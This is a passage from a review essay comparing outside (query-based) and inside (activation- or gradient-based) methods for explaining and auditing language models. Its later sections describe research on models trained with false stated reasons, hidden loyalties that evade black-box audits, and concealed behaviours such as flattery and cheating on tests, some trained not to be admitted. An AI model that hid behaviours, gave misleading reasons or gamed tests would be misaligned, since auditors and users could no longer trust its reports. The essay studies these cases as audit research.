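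Sometimes it isn't clear what it would mean to change one attribute and leave the rest alone. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) instructs its editor to change the gender in "Person 1 is a gay man" by writing "gay woman". This keeps the word "gay" but changes whom the person is attracted to. An edit that kept the person attracted to men would say "straight woman". Both edits are reasonable, and they may affect a model differently.

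In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) offer a remedy for unintended changes that an editor makes every time. They studied reward models, which score a language model's responses and help to train it. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos.

One review scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after the rewrite, which suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. It scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0. Neither rewrite contains typing errors, so correcting them doesn't affect this comparison. Over many reviews, the estimates from single rewrites moved further from zero as the number of typing errors rose, while the estimates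 from double rewrites stayed close to it.

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right average under two assumptions. The stray changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of everything else. The first assumption would fail if a model added more words when making a text positive than when making it negative. Where the assumptions hold, the correction can matter a great deal. It suggests the preference for long answers that others found in reward models may be mostly an artefact of comparing long answers with short ones that also differ in other ways.

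Other researchers try to make the edits narrower. In the dataset for *A Removal Based Approach*, most attributes have their own short clause, so the editor can change that clause without changing the others. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes an editor that changes every sign of a person's gender, including names inside email addresses. The editor must leave even awkward phrasing alone, and it may report that an edit is impossible. A second model judges each rewrite. For mathematics questions that include a sentence of opinion, the edit only replaces or removes that sentence, so it is exact.

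The objection therefore holds for most edits but doesn't rule out the approach. A stray change is harmless if it doesn't affect the output, and an explainer can often test this by making that change alone, as with the remark about the sister. However, someone has to think of each stray change before testing it.

### Explaining behaviour in ordinary conversations

Most of these studies begin with a concept that the researchers chose. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, start with something odd that a model did and look for its cause. Their automated method, CHIVE, has four steps:

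1. Sample: run the model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen: have an investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the responses to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour.
3. Investigate: let the investigator edit the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and collect 30 new responses to each version. Another model answers the yes-or-no question for every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour.
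4. Verify: have a judge model score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one investigation, Google's model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the output of a line of code. The function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but the model's answer was 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Changing one name at a time gave these approximate error rates:

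| | Second name is "min" | Second name is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| First name is "max" | 87% | 7% |
| First name is neutral | 17% | 3% |

Most of the errors occur only when both names are present. Further edits ruled out other explanations. The short names "a" and "b" might have helped only because they were short, but "multiplier" and "offset" also reduced the error rate to about 10 per cent. "Upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, left it at 57 per cent. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference. It helps to use several edits that make the same intended change but differ in other ways, because the same stray effect is unlikely to occur in all of them.

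Karvonen and colleagues take their correct answers only from the measured results, not from the investigator's explanations. They turn these results into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims are still plausible, because the investigator thought those edits were worth trying.

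For Gemma, 1,408 investigations yielded 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues kept 1,637 of these by selecting claims with a concrete cause and balancing true and false ones. They then dropped 204 because a new attempt at the same edit didn't reproduce the result. They dropped another 139, about one in twelve of the 1,637, because a judge found that the edit had changed more than one thing, even though a capable model had made it.

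The remaining 1,294 claims tested tools that read a model's activations. A predictor model read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also consult one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. The table gives the AUC for three predictors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

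| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims without the filters.

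The tools did influence the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus became less accurate on edits that changed the behaviour (from 73 to 63 per cent) and more accurate on edits that didn't (from 74 to 81 per cent). The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but in a sample of 479 claims where the edit had worked, they stated the causal link between the two for only three.

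In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, and it filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the description of an unrelated tool, where "xqc" was a default value. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly forecast that changing the default wouldn't change Gemma's answer.

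These results don't show that internal access is useless. Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. They didn't test methods that trace a network's weights or circuits. CHIVE also selects behaviour that a prompt edit can explain, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that internal tools matter most where no such edit exists. Similar tools had helped in tests such as AuditBench, in which researchers train a model to hide a behaviour.

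The study gives a strong reason to run the experiment whenever possible. An investigation for the test data cost about two dollars, and its outcome was the standard for judging every prediction. An experiment can also correct a model's stated reasons. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14, its written reasoning cited the popularity of *Phineas and Ferb*. But the model chose the show in 30 of 30 responses when it came first in the list and in only 4 of 30 when it came last.

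Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Two Qwen models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUC, including on conversations from a different source. To find out whether a model has special knowledge of itself, they trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on the same data about each other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The models had evidently learned from the experimental records, and there was no sign that they used private access to their internals.

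### Image classes in words

Concepts in images are just as hard to set directly. In *UNBOX*, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) search for a description of each class an image classifier recognises, using only the classifier's output probabilities. A text-to-image model draws a picture from a short description, and the classifier returns its probability for the class. Language models then revise the description, making larger changes when the probability is low and smaller ones when it is high. After many rounds, the words that produced high probabilities become the description of the class.

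Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, and on Waterbirds and CelebA, two datasets with known misleading associations. They report results competitive with methods that read the classifier's weights or gradients. They also describe the results as insight into the classifier's internal reasoning, which overstates what a method that uses only the classifier's outputs can show.

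A high-scoring description also doesn't show which part of the picture matters. If "a gull over the sea" gets a high probability for "seabird", the classifier may be responding to the gull, the sea or both. Testing this would require images of a gull over a field and of a sea without a gull, and a check that the image generator hadn't put water in the field.

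## Language models with known decision rules

Nobody knows exactly which rules an ordinary language model has learned, so researchers can check an explanation of it only by running more experiments. If they instead train a rule into the model themselves, they have a correct answer to compare the explanation with. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, used 720 models with planted rules to test which explanation methods help to predict a model's decisions. (Ziqian Zhong was also first author of *The Clock and the Pizza*.)

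### The planted rules

All 720 models are further-trained copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small language model from Google. Each copy makes one kind of yes-or-no decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether to break a safety policy. The input text gives the values of ten named fields. Five have two possible values, such as "new" or "used", and five are numbers, such as a price.

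Each rule is a random decision tree that uses between one and four of the ten fields. The number of fields is the tree's depth, and every path tests each chosen field once. For example, in one tree of depth 3, the answer is yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it was right on more than 95 per cent of new examples. They put the rule in the weights rather than the prompt because an explanation method could have read it in the prompt.

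The test has four steps:

1. Draw 10 inputs at random from a set of 100 and record the model's decisions on them.
2. Give these 10 inputs and decisions to GPT-5.1, together with the output of at most one explanation method for the same inputs, and have it write down the rule.
3. Have GPT-4.1 apply the written rule to the other 90 inputs.
4. Count how often the predictions match the model's decisions.

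The baseline is GPT-5.1 given only the ten queries. Like TREPAN, it learns a rule from the network's answers, but it can't choose the inputs.

### Asking a model for its reasons

A second outside method is to ask the language model why it made a decision, which requires no access to the weights. Someone who changes an input and sees the decision change has observed an effect of that input, but the model's stated reason is only more output and may be false.

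Zhong and colleagues therefore trained the models under three conditions. Some models learned only to give decisions. Others learned to add a short, true reason that cited the fields and thresholds behind the decision. The rest learned to give the right decision with a false reason taken from a tree that used none of the same fields. In the policy example, a model trained to give false reasons still answers yes when oversight is low, logging is off and risk is high, but it cites an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score.

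To get a reason, the researchers start the model's reply with its decision and the word "because", then let the model continue for ten tokens (words or parts of words). The decision is already fixed, so asking for a reason can't change it.

### The inside methods

The main inside methods work as follows:

- *Gradient attribution* measures how strongly the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" would respond to a tiny change in the internal representation of each input token. Adding up the results for a field's tokens gives the field's score.
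- *RelP*, short for relevance patching, is a variant that uses modified rules to trace the output back through the layers.
- The *logit lens* converts the state of an intermediate layer directly into output words, as if it were the last layer, to show which words the model favours at that stage.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a short description, such as "car brands".
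- *Circuit tracing* builds a graph of the features through which the input affects the output, with a strength for each connection.

### Results

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three kinds of decision and the four depths. The 90 per cent confidence intervals extend about two percentage points either way.

| Added to the ten queries | Access | No reasons trained | True reasons | False reasons |
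|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | Outside | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's stated reasons | Outside | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | Inside | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | Inside | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Inside | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | Inside | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | Inside | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models gave true reasons, asking for them worked at least as well as any inside method. But even true reasons didn't allow perfect prediction. A tree of depth 4 has 16 paths, and ten reasons can describe at most ten of them. Ten tokens may also be too few to state a reason with four conditions.

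False reasons lowered accuracy slightly. GPT-5.1 included irrelevant fields in its rules more often than expected by chance (21.8 against 15.2 per cent), so the false reasons misled it.

In the conditions without true reasons, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points to the baseline. No other inside method added more than half a point in any condition. Zhong and colleagues describe these other methods as within about one point of the baseline, but circuit tracing was 2.3 points below it when the models gave true reasons.

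The advantage of gradients looks smaller in light of a program Zhong and colleagues wrote that uses no internal information. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit all ten decisions and has them vote on each new input. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three conditions, and with false reasons it was only 0.2 points behind RelP. The program had an advantage because it was designed for decision trees, whereas GPT-5.1 wasn't told that the rule was one. Even so, its scores suggest that some of the information RelP added was already in the ten queries and that GPT-5.1 had failed to extract it.

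The depth of the tree mattered far more than the method. Without trained reasons, the baseline's score fell from 94.4 per cent at depth 1 to 57.2 at depth 4, and RelP's fell from 96.6 to 60.8. RelP was still good at identifying relevant fields at depth 4, where 80.8 per cent of the fields named in the rules GPT-5.1 wrote with it were relevant, compared with 50.1 per cent for the baseline. But the rules written with RelP named fewer than half of the relevant fields, and a tree of depth 4 has 15 tests whose thresholds the predictor must find.

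### Why most inside methods added little

A model has to represent a car's price to read a description that includes it, whether or not the price affects the decision. Zhong and colleagues think most of the tools detect what a model represents rather than what it uses. To check this, they took each tool's scores for the five two-valued fields in the car task and measured how much of the variation depended on which field was scored, and how much more depended on whether the field was in the rule.

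| Tool | Variation due to which field it is (%) | Further variation due to being in the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3 | 19.0 |
| Logit lens | 46.8 | 2.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by distinctive features | 32.9 | 0.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradients | 0.5 | 0.1 |

RelP and gradient scores also separated relevant from irrelevant fields well, with average AUCs of 0.90 and 0.85, while the sparse autoencoders performed at chance.

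The two helpful methods both estimate how the output responds to changes in the input. They need the weights, but they measure the same kind of input-output relation that someone without access to the weights can find by editing the text. Pando doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful to the mechanism, so a circuit graph could be correct about some internal steps and still not help GPT-5.1 predict decisions.

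Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent, Claude Code, search for better tools, but this made little difference. The agent tried 78 variants in about 25 hours. The best scored 82.7 per cent on the car task, compared with 80.7 for RelP, and still relied on gradients.

Even methods based on gradients don't always depend on what a model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the highlighted images before and after. The images from plain gradients changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed, so they couldn't have explained anything the network had learned.

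These images had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures from an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model. When they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, Integrated Gradients still produced plausible pictures of the digits, although many of its scores changed sign.

Guided Backpropagation alters gradients during the backward pass by setting negative values to zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all methods that left gradients unaltered were sensitive to the weights, but that the results depended on how the weights were randomised. RelP also alters the backward calculation, and it did best among the inside methods in Pando, so altering gradients isn't always a mistake.

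### A limit on what internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any inside method can improve predictions. Let D be the recorded queries, V the model's stated reasons, W the output of an inside method, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information, then

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

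The last term, I(Y; W | D, V, X), is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much W reveals, on average, about the decision to someone who already knows D, V and X. The unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss gives about 0.69 nats of information. If an inside method provides 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, so the method can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

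A simple case comes very close to this limit. Suppose the queries and reasons leave the chance of "yes" at 50 per cent, and the inside method then moves it to 60 or 40 per cent, equally often. The best guess is now right 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the method has provided 0.0201 nats of information.

The proof uses the fact that accuracy can't rise by more than the average change in the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits this change in terms of the information provided.

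If the queries and reasons already determine the decision, the information is zero and no inside method can improve the best prediction. For example, someone who has submitted all 32 inputs to the five-input perceptron already knows every output. The weights can't help that person predict the output, though they may still help them understand the mechanism.

The limit applies to the best possible predictor. A weaker one can benefit from a tool that provides no new information, because the tool may make a difficult inference for it. The success of the tree-voting program suggests that GPT-5.1 benefited in this way.

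### Ten random queries

Inside methods have the biggest advantage when there are few queries. Zhong and colleagues repeated the test with 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 queries. With three queries, RelP led the baseline by 10.1 to 10.3 points in the conditions with no trained reasons and with false ones. With ten, its leads were 4.7 and 3.7 points, respectively. With more queries, every method improved and the gaps narrowed further, but the ranking stayed the same.

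The predictor also couldn't choose its queries, which matters even for simple rules. Suppose a model recommends a car exactly when its fuel economy is 32 miles per gallon or less, and the explainer knows only that the rule uses one field. The explainer first queries a car with every field at its lowest or first value, which the model recommends. Switching half of the fields to their highest or second value shows which half contains the relevant one, and repeated halving finds it among ten fields in four queries. Fuel economy ranges from 10 to 60, which leaves 50 possible thresholds. Six more queries find the right one, so eleven chosen queries identify the rule exactly.

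Ten queries are too few to identify the deepest trees, however well the explainer chooses them. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. A tree of depth 4 has 16 endpoints, and even if the explainer already knows the fields and thresholds, there are 12,870 ways to make exactly half of those endpoints "yes".

One of the researchers explains in a recap, *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, that they wanted every method to be given the same inputs. If predictors chose their own, differences in how well they chose would distort the comparison. This is a good reason for the design, but someone who has a model's weights can also run the model as often as they like, so in practice they rarely have to choose between gradients and ten random queries.

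Zhong and colleagues used many more queries to establish which fields mattered. For each field, they drew 10,000 new values while holding the other fields fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the output changed more than 1 per cent of the time. This procedure recovered the fields in the planted trees. It needs only inputs and outputs, so it is an outside method, and with enough well-chosen queries it provided the standard for judging every method's choice of fields.

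### Planted rules and natural ones

According to the recap, Pando's negative results deserve more trust than its positive ones. A rule that a model learns from 100,000 examples of one narrow task may differ from anything it learns in ordinary training. Each field in Pando also appears in its own few words, so gradients are easy to add up by field, whereas the relevant concept in a real audit might be a tone or an implication spread over a whole conversation.

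The tools behind the negative results might have missed a rule that a copy stored in a form the original model never used. The researchers used sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing tools built for the original Gemma model and didn't adapt them to the 720 copies, partly because of the cost. They also worried that training the tools on relevant data would reveal more of the models' decisions. Mixing general text into the copies' training, which might have kept them closer to the original, didn't help.

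Tests without planted decision rules have also found problems with sparse autoencoders. These networks approximate an activation vector x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is the direction of a learned feature and zⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features. Training rewards an accurate approximation that uses few features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs they tested reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth recovered 43 per cent of the features.

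Korznikov and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on real language models, including Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with versions that had some components fixed at or near random values. The partly random versions did about as well on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features were and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the features a model uses. The poor results in Pando probably aren't due only to its unusual models.

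### Stated reasons in ordinary models

The Pando models that gave true reasons did so because Zhong and colleagues trained them to. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models without planted rules, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Other language models then predicted each model's answer to a question that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

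The explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points. To compare models that are easy and hard to predict, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The results ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. On the same measure, the stated reasons in Pando scored 33 per cent when they were true and −8 per cent when they were false. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that ordinary explanations contain information about what models do.

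Still, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. This one extra query showed that the stated principle didn't explain the choice.

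Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models know things about how they decide that an observer can't derive from inputs and outputs. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the other models had explained a single answer and had no record of how the first model answered other questions. Studies that train models on such records have had mixed results. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2025) found that on simple tasks models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on that behaviour did. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in predicting the effects of edits to a prompt.

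In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained language models to choose between options, such as flats, by giving each attribute a particular random weight. They then asked the models to report these weights. The paper concludes that language models can describe complex internal processes behind their decisions. Because the weights are known, researchers can check the reports against them, which is a stricter test than whether the reports sound plausible. The result also fits a smaller observation in the Pando recap that models trained only to give decisions sometimes gave relevant reasons.

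*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that asking for an explanation may change the decision, that models may give coherent but misleading reasons to please the user, and that answers vary from one run to the next. In Pando, the decision comes before the reason, so asking for the reason doesn't change the decision. Repeated runs can deal with the variation in answers. Misleading reasons are harder to deal with because they can look just like true ones.

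If people can test a model's explanation, they don't have to take it on trust. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explain a prediction by proposing a small edit to the input that would reverse the prediction. Running the model on the edited input shows whether the edit works. Larger models more often proposed edits that worked, with a correlation of 0.87 between model size and success. However, Mayne and colleagues found a clear improvement with size in only one family of open-weight models and no clear trend among commercial ones, so size alone is a poor reason to trust an untested explanation.

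## Finding hidden behaviours in language models

The planted rules in Pando applied to every input, so even ten random queries gave some information about them. Other behaviours appear only in particular conversations, so an explanation can be right about every input anyone has tried and still miss them. Of the five conditions for explaining a model from outside, those on coverage and the number of queries are the hardest to meet for such behaviours.

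### How many random queries it takes

If a behaviour appears on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random queries all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it appears on one input in 100,000, the chance that 10,000 queries all miss it is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent.

| How often the behaviour appears | Chance that 10,000 random queries miss it | Random queries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
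| 1 input in 100 | practically 0 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | about 3 million |

A behaviour this rare can still matter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 queries would appear about 10,000 times in a billion.

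Coverage is easy when a fault affects many inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predicted how stroke patients would fare. Some models underestimated the risk for a subgroup that made up 6 to 13 per cent of patients. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could submit any invented patients but saw only the predictions, and it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. For two networks without planted flaws, Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights. The surrogates it wrote then explained 95.1 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs, compared with 94.7 per cent from queries alone.

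GPT-6 Astra reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60 per cent failed. Most of the failed reports described real features of the models that were too small to count, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find in the model at all. Liu and Yang wrote a script to look for the three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24.

### Searching with a hypothesis

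Suppose a model flatters users half the time when they say they work for a certain company. If one conversation in 50,000 contains such a statement, the behaviour appears in one conversation in 100,000. An auditor who suspects that employers matter could list 200 companies and write five prompts for each. If the right company is on the list, these 1,000 queries have a 97 per cent chance of producing the flattery at least once, while 10,000 random queries have about a 10 per cent chance.

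An auditor who samples inputs at random needs more samples when the trigger is rarer. A directed search takes longer when there are more possible triggers to try, and it finds nothing if the right one isn't among them.

An auditor can also use directed queries to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The method is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the behaviour common, then corrects for the difference from the ordinary distribution p:

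probability of the behaviour = average over inputs from q of [p(x)/q(x) × (1 if the behaviour appears, otherwise 0)]

In the example, the auditor might mention the right company in half of 100 test conversations. That is 25,000 times as often as usual, so each of these conversations gets a weight of 1/25,000. If about 25 of them show the flattery, the estimate is 25/100 × 1/25,000, or one in 100,000.

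In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this idea on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They looked for output words that the models produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and measured the true rates with about four billion random samples. The methods they tested could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling gave better estimates than methods that extrapolated from the model's activations or output scores, and both did better than random sampling.

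These results also support internal access, because Wu and Hilton used gradients to decide which inputs to try. Extrapolating from activations can also estimate the probability of a behaviour that nobody has managed to trigger. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that searches over inputs often find no example of the rarest outputs and so return an estimate of zero. Their method works on activations and breaks a tiny probability into larger ones, for instance by treating a one-in-a-million event as six successive one-in-ten events. But its estimates depend on how well a fitted distribution describes the real activations, and Parulekar and Liu tested it only on small models.

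Jones and colleagues get more information from each prompt by measuring its probability of producing the unwanted output, even when the model usually refuses. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts. If P(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, −log P(n) falls by roughly the same proportion each time n increases tenfold.

Suppose P is 0.01 per cent for 100 prompts and 0.1 per cent for 1,000. Its negative natural logarithm falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 5.2 and then 3.9, so the forecast for P is about 0.6 per cent for 10,000 prompts and 2 per cent for 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes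 that the test prompts come from the same source as real ones. It is also unlikely to help with a behaviour switched on by a specific trigger, because prompts without the trigger may give no sign of it.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, show that auditors may need a specific hypothesis to find a hidden behaviour. They trained models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of conversations that included both the right circumstances and the right politician. Five simple outside techniques never revealed it to auditors who didn't know the politician, even when they knew the circumstances. When auditors knew the politician but not the circumstances, the best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts on one model, and most did worse. Lamerton and Roger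 compared only outside techniques on the finished models, so their results don't show whether inside tools would have done better. A monitor that read the training data did pick out examples used to plant the behaviour.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared outside and inside tools in searches where the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They trained 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others depend on the situation. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when specific legislation comes up.

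Each behaviour occurs in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents that described the model as having it. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained all the models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker and a stronger version of this training.

The auditor is an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 set-ups it can give the model background instructions and talk with it over several turns, and in 12 of them it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens of its own, the agent makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if another language model judges any of the guesses to be right, even if the agent has not confirmed that guess. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on every model.

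Three of the outside tools let the agent query the model in other ways, by having it continue raw text, write the user's next message, or continue a reply whose opening words the agent has chosen. Each also has an automated version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results. The last outside tool provides records of test conversations held by Petri, an automated auditing program.

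The five inside tools are sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour. The table gives the overall success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report.

| Added to ordinary chat | Access | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text continuation, automated | Outside | 58.0 |
| User messages, automated | Outside | 53.2 |
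| Chosen reply openings, automated | Outside | 51.6 |
| Nothing | Outside | 35.5 |
| The same three techniques, not automated | Outside | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Records of Petri's conversations | Outside | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | Inside | 22.3 |

How a model had learned its behaviour made a large difference. On document-trained models with the weaker training against admitting the behaviour, inside tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On conversation-trained models with the weaker training, the rate stayed between 33 and 35 per cent with or without these tools. With the stronger training, inside tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained models.

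The best outside tool, automated text continuation, was just as uneven. It succeeded on 86.6 per cent of runs with one group of document-trained models and 82.6 per cent with the other. Its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies an average of only about 31 per cent on the conversation-trained models. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may well reproduce parts of them when it continues raw text, so this tool's lead depends heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours. On the hardest group, conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

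### What made the tools useful

The successful outside tools often gave the agent a hypothesis. With chat alone, the agent rarely found that a model praised researchers from Anthropic, and no inside tool helped. When the helper had the model write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

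Inside tools can also suggest hypotheses. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles raised the number to 14, and two of the automated outside tools raised it to 15.

But the agent often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, yet the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Steering towards honesty, by contrast, produced misleading evidence. It made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

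AuditBench doesn't compare outside and inside access on equal terms. Without automation, the three outside techniques did no better than chat, so their advantage came from the many varied prompts that a helper wrote for them. None of the inside tools had such a helper. Three of them read activations only on 50 fixed, general prompts, so they could also miss a behaviour those prompts didn't bring out. A fairer test would give both kinds of tool the same varied prompts.

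Sheshadri and colleagues note other limits. Narrow training may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make these behaviours easier to find than ones that develop in ordinary training. The main results come from a single base model. Every model showed its behaviour in a substantial share of scenarios written to bring it out, so AuditBench provides little evidence about behaviours that need one exact trigger.

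### The dispute over auditors' access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that outside auditors need more than the ability to query a model. A model has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Gradients help them find inputs that cause failures, including strings of text that a person would be unlikely to try. Further training can reveal abilities that a model doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

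They concede that some outside methods of provoking failures are competitive with inside ones, especially for language models. Their more basic argument is that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. This is right. Without such assumptions, even someone who has tried 31 of the five-input perceptron's 32 inputs can't be sure of its output on the last one.

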